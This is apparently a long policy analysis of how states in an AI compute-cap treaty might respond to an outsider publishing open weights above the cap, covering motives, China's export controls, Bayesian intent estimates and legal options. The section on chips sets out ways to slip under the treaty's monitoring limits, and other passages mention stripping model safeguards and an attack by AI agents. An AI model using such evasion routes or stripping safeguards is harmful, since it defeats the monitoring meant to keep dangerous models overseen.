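The reward for staying outside the treaty grows as more states join, because each new party holds back another group of competitors. The outsider also benefits from any safety the parties' restraint produces. Investors and researchers who dislike the cap may move to the outsider's country. Environmental economists call a similar pattern carbon leakage, in which part of the heavy industry in countries that tax emissions moves to countries that don't.

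Publishing the weights also becomes more attractive, because a party state can order its companies to stop buying a foreign AI service but will find it much harder to stop the use of published weights. An outsider gains less if it depends on the parties' chips or on distilling their newest models.

A release can do serious damage without any hostile aim, so the size of the damage is poor evidence of intent. An outsider that profits from the cap has a reason to want the treaty to survive, because it would lose its advantage if the parties' laboratories resumed training above the cap. A purely commercial firm is therefore unlikely to be a total spoiler. A government has more reason to want the treaty gone, for example if it expects the parties to use the treaty against it or believes they are secretly breaking the cap.

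### Why developers publish their weights

Most of the evidence on motives concerns Chinese developers. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, offers five explanations: low training costs, prestige, damage to American competitors' business, state-backed capital, and demand for Chinese cloud services and equipment. It rejects a sixth, that Chinese firms publish because they lack the chips to serve users themselves.

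Low cost is the simplest explanation for a release, but it only explains why a firm can afford to give a model away, not why it would want to. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000, although this excludes the much larger cost of the underlying V3 model. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the savings to distillation, efficient designs and Chinese laboratories' habit of building on each other's published work. The cost is no longer so low, as the same paper cites an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026.

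A shortage of computing capacity would explain more. A developer can train a model on a fixed stock of chips, but it needs more chips to serve customers as it gains users. If it publishes the weights, other companies will run the model on their own chips, and the developer will still become known. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) supports this explanation, reporting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power.

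Kotasthane and colleagues disagree, saying that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity and that Alibaba, which has the most, has also published the most. The second point has weakened since they wrote in August. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. ByteDance, another very large company, keeps its Doubao models closed. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which have far fewer chips, still publish. This is roughly what we would expect if chip shortages mattered, although Alibaba may also have been reacting to new export rules.

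Firms give commercial reasons for publishing their models. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models increase demand for computing, which Alibaba sells, and its cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to September 2025. Li Zixuan of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said that the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded Zhipu's leaders that publishing could bring fame and paying customers. He added that American customers would not trust a Chinese firm's closed service, saying "people just don't accept your API". Trust would matter even more under a treaty that made party states suspicious of foreign AI services.

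Among the motives for publishing a model, weakening competitors comes closest to trying to undermine the treaty. A free model that is good enough for most work limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less money for research. In March 2024, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company in the lead would be irrational to publish, and that "It's the laggards who might do that instead", in order to stir things up. Moonshot had not yet published its models and had no publishing policy to defend, so his statement is better evidence than most later ones. But he was describing an attack on rival firms, not on a treaty. A cap would harm those firms more than a free model could, so a developer with this motive should welcome the treaty.

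Prestige motivates both founders and officials. Liang has said that open source is more a cultural matter than a commercial one, and that contributing to it "earns us respect". In September 2026 an assistant commerce minister, Zhang Li, announced that people around the world had downloaded Chinese AI models more than 10 billion times, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The Chinese government also wants influence over how other countries use AI. In July, 29 countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

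State support makes all of this easier. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training, and state-owned banks provide cheap capital. This support has produced a crowded market, with 820 language models registered by early 2026, and competition pushes prices towards zero. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) profiles four families of Chinese open models and finds a wide range of developers with different commercial strategies. It concludes that government support contributed substantially to their success but was not the only cause. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough and think Beijing recognised the political value of open models only afterwards.

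These motives overlap, and all of them existed without a treaty. An official who sees a Chinese firm publish a model above the cap should therefore start by assuming that the firm would probably have published it without the treaty. The same assumption applies to firms elsewhere. Mistral sells independence from closed American services, and Meta published its Llama models while it had plenty of chips.

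### How China's policy developed in 2026

Some evidence supports a more suspicious reading, that Beijing encourages publication because foreign governments cannot control published weights. In June 2026 Zhang Huibin and a co-author wrote that Chinese open models could spread in ways that would be hard to block through American regulation. They are academics rather than officials, but Cheung and Wang think Beijing's policy also takes advantage of this gap in American law.

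If defeating foreign controls were Beijing's main aim, it should want the strongest possible models published with few obstacles. Its conduct in 2026 was more cautious. At a Supreme People's Court meeting in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security.

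On 7 July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* adds that the limits under discussion extended to open models and could damage Beijing's offer of cheap AI to poorer countries.

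Xi Jinping's call for openness at the World AI Conference came ten days later, and many observers took it as a commitment to publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks they read too much into one line. Xi's next point was about security and control, and his wording on open source goes back to a 2017 plan written before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. He suggests that it had allowed releases so far perhaps because officials expected the Americans, who were about six months ahead, to meet any new danger first, which would leave China time to block the next release.

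The plans became public on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
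- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety

No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached the test's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Kimi K3 and three others meet its parameter threshold. The compute threshold is a hundred times the MIRI draft's cap. A Chinese firm could therefore publish a model far above a treaty's limit without using enough compute to concern its own government.

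China would ban the export of some technologies altogether. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

For open models, however, the proposal is much less strict than the thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the existing copies of K3. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source releases. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that these would let exports go ahead as soon as the developer registered them. According to the ministry's full answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), installing a controlled model on a foreign customer's own machines would need an export licence,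 while publishing it for everyone would, oddly, get one automatically. A government might write the rule this way to undermine foreign controls or simply to protect its open-source industry.

Developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, while the rest of the controls remain a proposal. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models, according to a state-media account cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). According to the same account, work on the proposal began in the first half of 2026, before K3 appeared. The controls therefore did not begin as a response to the American dispute over that model.

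By November, some firms had become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns exporters not to rely yet on the promised automatic licences.

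Beijing moved about two years earlier than Kotasthane and colleagues had expected, since they predicted that gradual restrictions would begin around late 2028. The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants both the benefits of open release and the power to stop a dangerous one. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, adds that Beijing is letting other countries know it has that power, which could become useful in a negotiation. A future release could still be meant to undermine a treaty, but Beijing's move makes it hard to argue that it wants every strong model published whatever the risk.

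Under the registration system, Beijing should now know about many large releases in advance, so it will find it harder to claim that a firm acted without its knowledge. But if licences are automatic, the fact that Beijing allowed a release will be weak evidence of its motives.

### Evidence of intent

Evidence suggests that a release was hostile only if it would be more likely after a hostile release than after a commercial one. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the release was hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the release was commercial. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. China's statement that its export rules target no particular country has a ratio close to 1, because any government would say that.

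Some models will be released close to a treaty conference by chance, even though the timing looks deliberate. Suppose treaty meetings take up four weeks a year and officials are watching ten foreign developers that each publish three models a year. If the release dates are random, two or three of the thirty models will come out in a meeting week, and officials will notice those and forget the others.

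They should also check whether the release date has another explanation. The Wire China (2026) puts the unveiling of Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech, though other reports put it on the 17th. The timing could reflect coordination with the government, or just an ordinary product launch, since Moonshot was exhibiting K3 at the conference where Xi spoke and a firm launching a product would choose that week anyway. ChinaTalk points out that the October proposal gives Chinese firms a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive. That reason would be enough to explain a burst of releases in early 2027, even without a treaty.

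General state subsidies to a developer are weak evidence that a release was meant to undermine the treaty, because they help pay for training whether or not the developer publishes the model. A payment that depends on publication would be much stronger evidence, especially if it applied only to models above the cap or covered revenue the developer gave up by publishing. Officials can look for such payments in the accounts of listed companies, which often report government grants, though a state could hide one by routing it through a bank or an investment fund.

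**A model open abroad but restricted at home.** If a government forbids its own companies to run a model because it is too dangerous, but lets the developer publish it for foreigners, commerce is a poor explanation for the release. Officials need to compare rules for the same thing in both places, whether weights or services. China censors and registers AI services offered to its public, so a Chinese chatbot can be more restricted than the downloadable model behind it for reasons unrelated to a treaty. China's policy on the weights themselves favors domestic users. The October proposal restricts exports, and Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing wants its government, banks and armed forces to hold weights so that they can run models offline. The cuts to K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities also count against a hostile aim, since someone trying to undermine the treaty would have left those abilities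 in.

An offer to stop publishing in return for concessions shows that a government is willing to bargain. It doesn't prove that the government arranged the release to win concessions, because a government can also seek them for ending something its firms were already doing. A threat to publish, made before the release, is much better evidence of that purpose. The demand can also help identify which of Stedman's types of spoiler the government is. A request for chips suggests a limited spoiler, repeated new demands a greedy one, and a demand that the parties abandon the cap a total one.

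Officials should also check whether the release makes business sense for the firm. Webster notes that Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host their models, which suggests a commercial motive. It would be more suspicious if a firm that normally sold access to its best model gave it away as soon as the treaty took effect, without seeking a share of hosting revenue or having a cloud business that would benefit. A written government instruction to publish would be the best evidence, but only an intelligence service or a defector is likely to supply one.

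### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose officials have studied the publisher's motives and think there is a 10% chance that it meant to undermine the treaty. This starting estimate is called the prior, and as odds it is 1 to 9.

They then find two signs. The release came in the week of a treaty conference, which they judge three times as likely if the release was hostile. The publisher's state media also gave the release heavy coverage, which they judge twice as likely. If the signs are independent, officials can multiply the odds by both ratios:

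(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 2 = 6 ÷ 9

Odds of 6 to 9 equal a probability of 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. The evidence has quadrupled the estimate, but a commercial motive is still more likely.

The timing of a release and its coverage in state media may not be independent signs. State media might cover any AI release heavily during a conference week, because their reporters are already writing about AI. Imagine 100 releases, of which 10 are hostile and 90 are commercial. Six of the hostile ones and 18 of the commercial ones fall in a conference week, so a hostile release is 3 times as likely to fall in one. Suppose that in those weeks state media promote 90% of the hostile releases and 75% of the commercial ones. A hostile release is then only 1.2 times as likely to be promoted. About 5.4 hostile releases and 13.5 commercial ones show both signs, so the probability that a release with both signs is hostile is 5.4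 ÷ 18.9, or 29%. If state media promoted every release in a conference week, the coverage would add no information and the probability would be 25%.

Intelligence reports often rely on the same source, and five reports from one source should count as one. Signs that a release was meant to undermine the treaty can overlap in the same way. For each new sign, officials should ask how surprising it would be if the release were commercial and they already knew about the other signs.

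Missing evidence also affects the estimate. Suppose officials search for a state payment tied to publication and find none. If such a search would find nothing in 70% of hostile cases and 95% of commercial ones, the likelihood ratio is about 0.74, which lowers the probability of hostile intent from 40% to 33%.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. The same two independent signs raise a prior of 2% to 11% and a prior of 30% to 72%, so two governments can agree on all the evidence and still disagree on the conclusion. Each should write down its prior before the next release, when it has no particular culprit in mind.

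The probability needed to justify punishment depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose punishing a firm that only wanted customers would cost the parties twice as much as they would gain by punishing a publisher that meant to undermine the treaty. Punishment is then worthwhile only if the probability of such intent is above two-thirds. At 40%, the parties would do better to ask the publisher's government what it wants and keep looking for evidence.

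## Restricting use of the model inside the treaty states

Treaty states can restrict a model at home without waiting for evidence of why its developer published it. They also have legal authority over their own agencies, companies and residents, but not over the outsider. A restriction's effect depends mainly on whether officials can find the people running the model.

The options range from rules about government equipment to a ban on having the file at all:

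| Restriction | Who must comply | How a breach comes to light | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices | Agencies and their staff | Device checks and network logs | Staff on their own phones, and everyone outside government |
| Procurement rules | Agencies, contractors and subcontractors | Contractors' reports, audits, whistleblowers | Firms with no government work, and suppliers who don't know what their software contains |
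| Security warnings | Nobody | There is nothing to breach | Anyone willing to take the risk |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that run the model for customers | Lawsuits or inspections, usually after some harm | Firms that run their own copy, and customers of foreign hosts |
| Ban on cloud hosting | Companies that run the model for customers | Price lists and test purchases | Firms with their own chips, customers who rent bare chips, and customers of foreign hosts |
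| Removal from download sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Searches for the file | Anyone with a copy, and users of foreign sites or file-sharing networks |
| Ban on possession | Everyone | Tip-offs, leaks, and searches made for other reasons | Anyone who keeps quiet |

### Government devices, procurement and warnings

A government can enforce a ban on its own devices fairly easily because it controls what its staff install. In the United States, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*, the Defense Information Systems Agency moved to block DeepSeek's models in January 2025, Commerce Department bureaus banned DeepSeek from government devices in March, and Congress restricted it in intelligence systems in December.

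Procurement rules extend this to companies that sell to the government. The main American example is an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued on 24 July 2026 and made public in October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they already use, unless they obtain an exception. The order doesn't apply to national security systems. Because it covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, it can reach software that doesn't carry the DeepSeek name, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out.

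Contractors do much of the enforcement themselves. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that they must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek on government work, and report anything they find within three business days. Even an honest contractor may miss DeepSeek's use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing its origin. For example, the developer of the coding tool Cursor built the tool's Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

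The order covers products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which clearly includes a fine-tuned copy of R1. Read strictly, the phrase might also include models that only borrow DeepSeek's published methods, as several now do. But DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, so it doesn't restrict the others. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A treaty state would do better to define the covered models by training compute or test results, and keep a public list of the known ones and their derivatives.

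DHS justified its order mostly by the risk that users' prompts would reach servers in China. That risk comes from DeepSeek's own app and website. When an agency runs the weights on its own machines, this "simply cannot happen", Kyle Miller of Georgetown University told Nikkei Asia in an article that KrASIA republished. (DHS also said the models might contain malware. Jason Corso, an AI professor quoted in the same article, thinks a hidden backdoor is possible in theory but knows of no documented case.) A treaty state that objects to a model's capabilities should say so from the start, because the privacy argument no longer applies once people run private copies.

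Security warnings have no legal force, but they can influence cautious companies. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the US government would rely on "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. He also thought the government should avoid scaring the big cloud companies away from Chinese models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers". Warnings would therefore probably deter banks and hospitals, which have regulators to worry about, but have much less effect on a small software firm that wants a cheap model.

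### Hosting companies, download sites and private copies

Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 rent access to it, because few own enough chips to run it. A government can therefore restrict much of its use by regulating the companies that host it. It could make them liable for harm customers do with the model, or require security checks before they offer it. Hosts would have to log requests and block the ones that look like attacks, and some would drop the model to avoid the cost.

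A ban on hosting is simpler to police. Hosts advertise, so an official can find them and buy access. If officials suspect that a host has renamed the model, they can put the same questions to the renamed model and a known copy and compare the answers. But customers can rent chips and load the weights themselves, and the cloud company may not know what they are running. Customers can also send their requests to a host in a non-party state, and the treaty states could stop that only by blocking internet traffic or payments.

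A ban on doing business with the developer achieves less than a ban on hosting the model, because a cloud company can download K3 and offer it without dealing with Moonshot AI. The exception is when the licence requires the company to deal with the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and a ban on dealings would make that agreement impossible.

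Both kinds of hosting rule can make attacks harder to detect. A host can see what its customers ask for and cut them off, but nobody monitors a private copy. If a ban leads a suspicious customer to buy chips and run the model in-house, the government loses its best chance of noticing an attack.

Next, the government has to get K3 off download sites before many people copy it. The 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, which is common in offices. A site can find exact copies by checking each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. But changing a single weight or converting the file to another format produces a different hash, so the site would also have to look for models with K3's structure under other names. People could still get the file from Chinese sites or from each other.

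Miotti's treaty text goes as far as banning possession. Corso considers a ban on use the most straightforward option for Washington, because nobody can reliably remove a model from the internet. A ban on use would work reasonably well on large companies, whose lawyers would insist on compliance and whose employees could report a breach. It would have little effect on individuals, because a file on a hard drive gives off no signal. A legislature would also have to decide how much someone must change K3 before it counts as a different model, and set a deadline for existing owners to delete their copies.

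These laws don't stop criminals who are already willing to break more serious laws, or attackers in other countries. Several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had been blocking DeepSeek on their own computers since early 2025, which protected them from leaks through the app but did not prevent these breaches.

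### The American debate of 2026

The American debate over Chinese open-weight models is the closest these options have come to a real test. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models using its powers to protect supply chains, but officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked them. On 20 July 2026, days after Moonshot AI unveiled K3, Axios reported that the idea was back. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarises the options, which included a sanctions list, security warnings, and an executive order making American hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. One of Axios's sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of procurement rules, threats of sanctions, and public pressure on companies that use the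 models.

The New York Times later reported that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries had spent weeks debating stronger measures. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that after much of Silicon Valley objected, the administration switched to making American models more competitive.

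The industry split largely along commercial lines. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and the New York Times reported that both had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI took a milder position in public, telling the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework rather than an argument against openness.

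Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model, led the opposition. On 24 July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to defend open models, and executives at Microsoft, Google and Meta shared his concern. They argued that open models speed up innovation and help defenders against cyberattacks. Nvidia also launched an alliance for open security tools, which grew from a handful of members to more than 230. Huang rejected distillation as a reason for a ban, telling Axios that learning from other sources is "fundamental to intelligence". Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money. That seems right, so officials should test each side's security claims themselves.

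Chinese commentators mostly argued that a ban would fail. In the state-run Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quoted the technology analyst Ma Jihua, who said that American companies were making a natural market choice and that Washington could not enforce restrictions against it. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, added that American companies benefit from Chinese models and that Chinese developers don't depend entirely on American computing. Gao and Huang (2026), in *GT investigates*, took up Ball's phrase and presented American security warnings as an attempt to frighten the world away from Chinese models. These writers have an obvious interest in the outcome, but American critics made much the same point about enforcement.

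Diplomacy probably also contributed to the retreat. Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September, and analysts expected both governments to avoid steps that might spoil the visit.

After the visit, the administration continued with narrower measures. By mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The DeepSeek order became public on 19 October. The next day, China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States withdraw it and said Washington should use the two countries' AI dialogue instead, according to *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (The Korea Times, 2026).

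In November, Reuters learned that the Trump administration was considering making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the disclosure rule as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, one of the companies it would affect, said it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers.

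In their report of 20 November, the House committees called on Congress and the administration to extend restrictions beyond DeepSeek to other Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their main proposals are to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Even these committees, which are among the strongest critics of Chinese AI in Washington, did not recommend a general ban on private use.

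The administration retreated to a policy of building better American models. A treaty state could not do that if the better model needed more compute than the cap allowed. Its companies would therefore have fewer substitutes than American companies had in 2026, and would probably resist a ban harder.

### What the DeepSeek bans did to use

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in different ways in the first half of 2025. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Australia removed DeepSeek's products from federal government systems and devices from 4 February. In mid-February, South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app, but existing users could keep using it and the website still worked. The suspension ended in late April, after DeepSeek changed its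 privacy terms. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful content.

South Korea got a concession because DeepSeek wanted to offer its app there. A developer with no local business would have had less reason to change anything. None of these measures made it illegal to download the weights, and American companies were hosting R1 within days of its release.

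Worldwide use grew quickly anyway. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites a US government finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. By August 2026, DeepSeek had the largest share of any developer, 27%, on OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens American customers requested through OpenRouter that month went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

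These numbers could overstate or understate the use of Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around on price, so they use more cheap Chinese models than the average company does. But OpenRouter can't count anyone who runs a private copy, and the House committees think spending data of this kind could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are.

The figures show that use can grow fast elsewhere despite bans on an app and on government devices. They can't show how much faster use would have grown without those bans, and they provide little evidence about a ban on hosting, which no large market has tried. A hosting ban would remove the model from the services where most American developers find it, so it would probably reduce ordinary commercial use a great deal. It would reduce dangerous use less, because dangerous users have the strongest reasons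 to keep a private copy.

### What American law allows

An American government that wanted to go further would face a First Amendment challenge. The precedent usually cited is Bernstein v. United States. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government treated publication as an export and required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The precedent is weaker than people often assume, because the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

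Other courts have since agreed that code can be speech, but they haven't always protected its publication. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges reasoned that the program was speech but also performed a function, which the government could regulate.

Whether model weights count as speech remains unsettled. Bernstein wrote his code partly so that other programmers could read it, and nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. But researchers do publish and study weights as part of their scientific work. Ordering a website to take down a published file or a researcher to delete a copy would raise a serious free-speech question, while refusing to buy a model for government offices would raise little. Joining a treaty wouldn't remove the constitutional limits, because the Supreme Court held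 in Reid v. Covert (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers, which come from a 2019 executive order, allow it to block or set conditions on the purchase, installation or use of information technology from suppliers under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". The department used them in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. The powers would cover Moonshot AI, because the department lists China as an adversary, but not Mistral, because France is not on the list. Congress would have to pass a new law to act against a French model in case A.

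The statute that grants these powers also forbids the president to restrict the import of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020, when they blocked restrictions on TikTok issued under the same statute. Developers and hosts would argue that published weights are informational materials too.

Congress has more freedom. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting. However, the Court relied on TikTok's collection of data from about 170 million Americans, and weights on a private machine collect none. To defend a ban on K3, the government would need evidence of what the model can do, so the independent tests would matter in court as well as in policy.

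### China's controls on publication

China's proposed export controls apply to developers before they publish a model, whereas American restrictions have mostly applied to users after publication. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry would not apply the controls to certain services when foreigners use them through websites, apps or an API.

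This makes sense for control, because the state can still have a service switched off after launch and has only a few dozen companies to watch instead of every user in the world. But ChinaTalk notes that Chinese officials are still working out what counts as exporting a model, since it isn't a physical item. For now, a developer must register if it sells or licenses the technology abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add further cases.

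Treaty states can copy this system for their own developers. They can't impose it on outsiders, but they could ask an outsider that already has such a system to use it on their behalf. If China were outside the treaty, for example, the parties could ask it to refuse automatic licences for models above an agreed level. China would give up less by doing this than by joining the treaty, because no foreign inspectors would enter its data centres.

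### Controlling chips instead of files

The American government can restrict a closed model quickly, but it couldn't have restricted K3 in the same way. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences before any foreigner could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Access stopped across most of the world, and Fable didn't return until 1 July.

In their notes to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues write that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using" models whose weights are already public, and they aim to prevent large modifications instead. They were discussing models released before the treaty begins, but a model that an outsider releases later would be just as hard to recall.

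Chips are easier to control than files, because nobody can copy an H100. The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters therefore makes it harder to run a very large model in private. The draft sets that limit by memory as well as speed, and the memory limit is the one that affects K3.

To run a model quickly, its owner has to fit the weights into the memory attached to the AI chips. Many developers store each parameter in 4 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so:

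- Kimi K3 needs 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB.
- Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB, or 1.28 TB.
- A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, slightly larger than Mistral Large 4, needs about 0.53 TB.

K3 is therefore too big for the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, while the model with 1.05 trillion parameters fits on seven H100s. Holding K3's weights on H200s would take ten of them, which would also need a monitored facility because they have 1.41 TB of memory in total, even though their combined speed is within the limit.

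K3 exceeds the limit by less than a tenth, though, and its owner has several ways to get under it. The first is stronger compression. At 3 bits per parameter, K3 would need 1.05 TB, which leaves about 0.23 TB for the text it is working on. The model would fit at anything below about 3.65 bits. Compression makes a model somewhat less accurate, but users often accept that. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the small American company Unsloth published a version it had shrunk from 720 GB to 131 GB.

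The owner can also use ordinary computer memory, which the draft doesn't count. Many servers can hold 2 TB of it. The drawback is speed. K3 has to read its 104 billion active parameters for each token it writes, which is 52 GB at 4 bits. A server that reads 500 GB a second would produce at most about ten tokens a second. That is fast enough for a conversation or for planning a crime. It is very slow for a long automated attack. At that speed, writing the 100 million tokens that the British and American testers allowed for each simulated attack would take nearly four months. (The real time would be shorter, because much of the total is text that the model reads, and it reads faster than it writes.)

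Someone could also split the model between two small clusters in different buildings. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a task, so this would be a breach. Inspectors would have trouble noticing it, since neither site would be large enough to attract attention.

Smaller derived models weaken the rule most. Someone can distil K3 into a much smaller model for one purpose, such as finding flaws in software. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of one that Alibaba released in August, needs 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and runs on a single gaming card. A distilled model of that size would lack K3's breadth, but an attacker may not need it. As algorithms improve, more of what K3 can do will fit into models of this size, so the memory limit will matter less each year.

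Even so, a limit on chips restricts how many copies of a model someone can run at once, and how fast. A criminal group running one slow copy is less dangerous than a group running a thousand fast ones. Restricting files cannot achieve this, because anyone who has the weights can make as many copies as they want.

Inspectors can also enforce a ban on a particular model at the facilities where chips are monitored. The MIRI draft permits these facilities to run existing AI, so the parties would have to add a list of models that they may not run. Under Article VII, operators can be required to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors can rerun a sample of the declared work. If an operator claims to be running a permitted model but is running K3, the outputs from the rerun won't match the operator's. Scher and colleagues warn that checking how people use a model is much harder than checking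 whether someone is training a new one. Identifying which model is running is easier than judging whether a customer's request is dangerous, which would require inspectors to read a lot of private material.

The United States has recently concentrated on chips as well. On 16 November it restricted remote access to advanced American chips to stop Chinese developers from training future models on machines in other countries, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The restriction does not affect models that have already been published.

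### What restrictions cost

A ban may hurt defenders more than attackers, because law-abiding security teams would stop using the banned model and attackers would not. In July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse and contain an attack by OpenAI's agents. Miller argues that open models suit this work because defenders can customise them and run them without guardrails, while a closed model may refuse to handle malicious code. Defenders who run a private copy also avoid sending details of their weaknesses to another company.

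Attackers already get a lot of help from these models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by GLM's developer for a few thousand dollars of computing. An American laboratory judged that model about as capable of building complete cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. These findings support making sure defenders can use Chinese models at least as strongly as they support the committee's case for restricting them.

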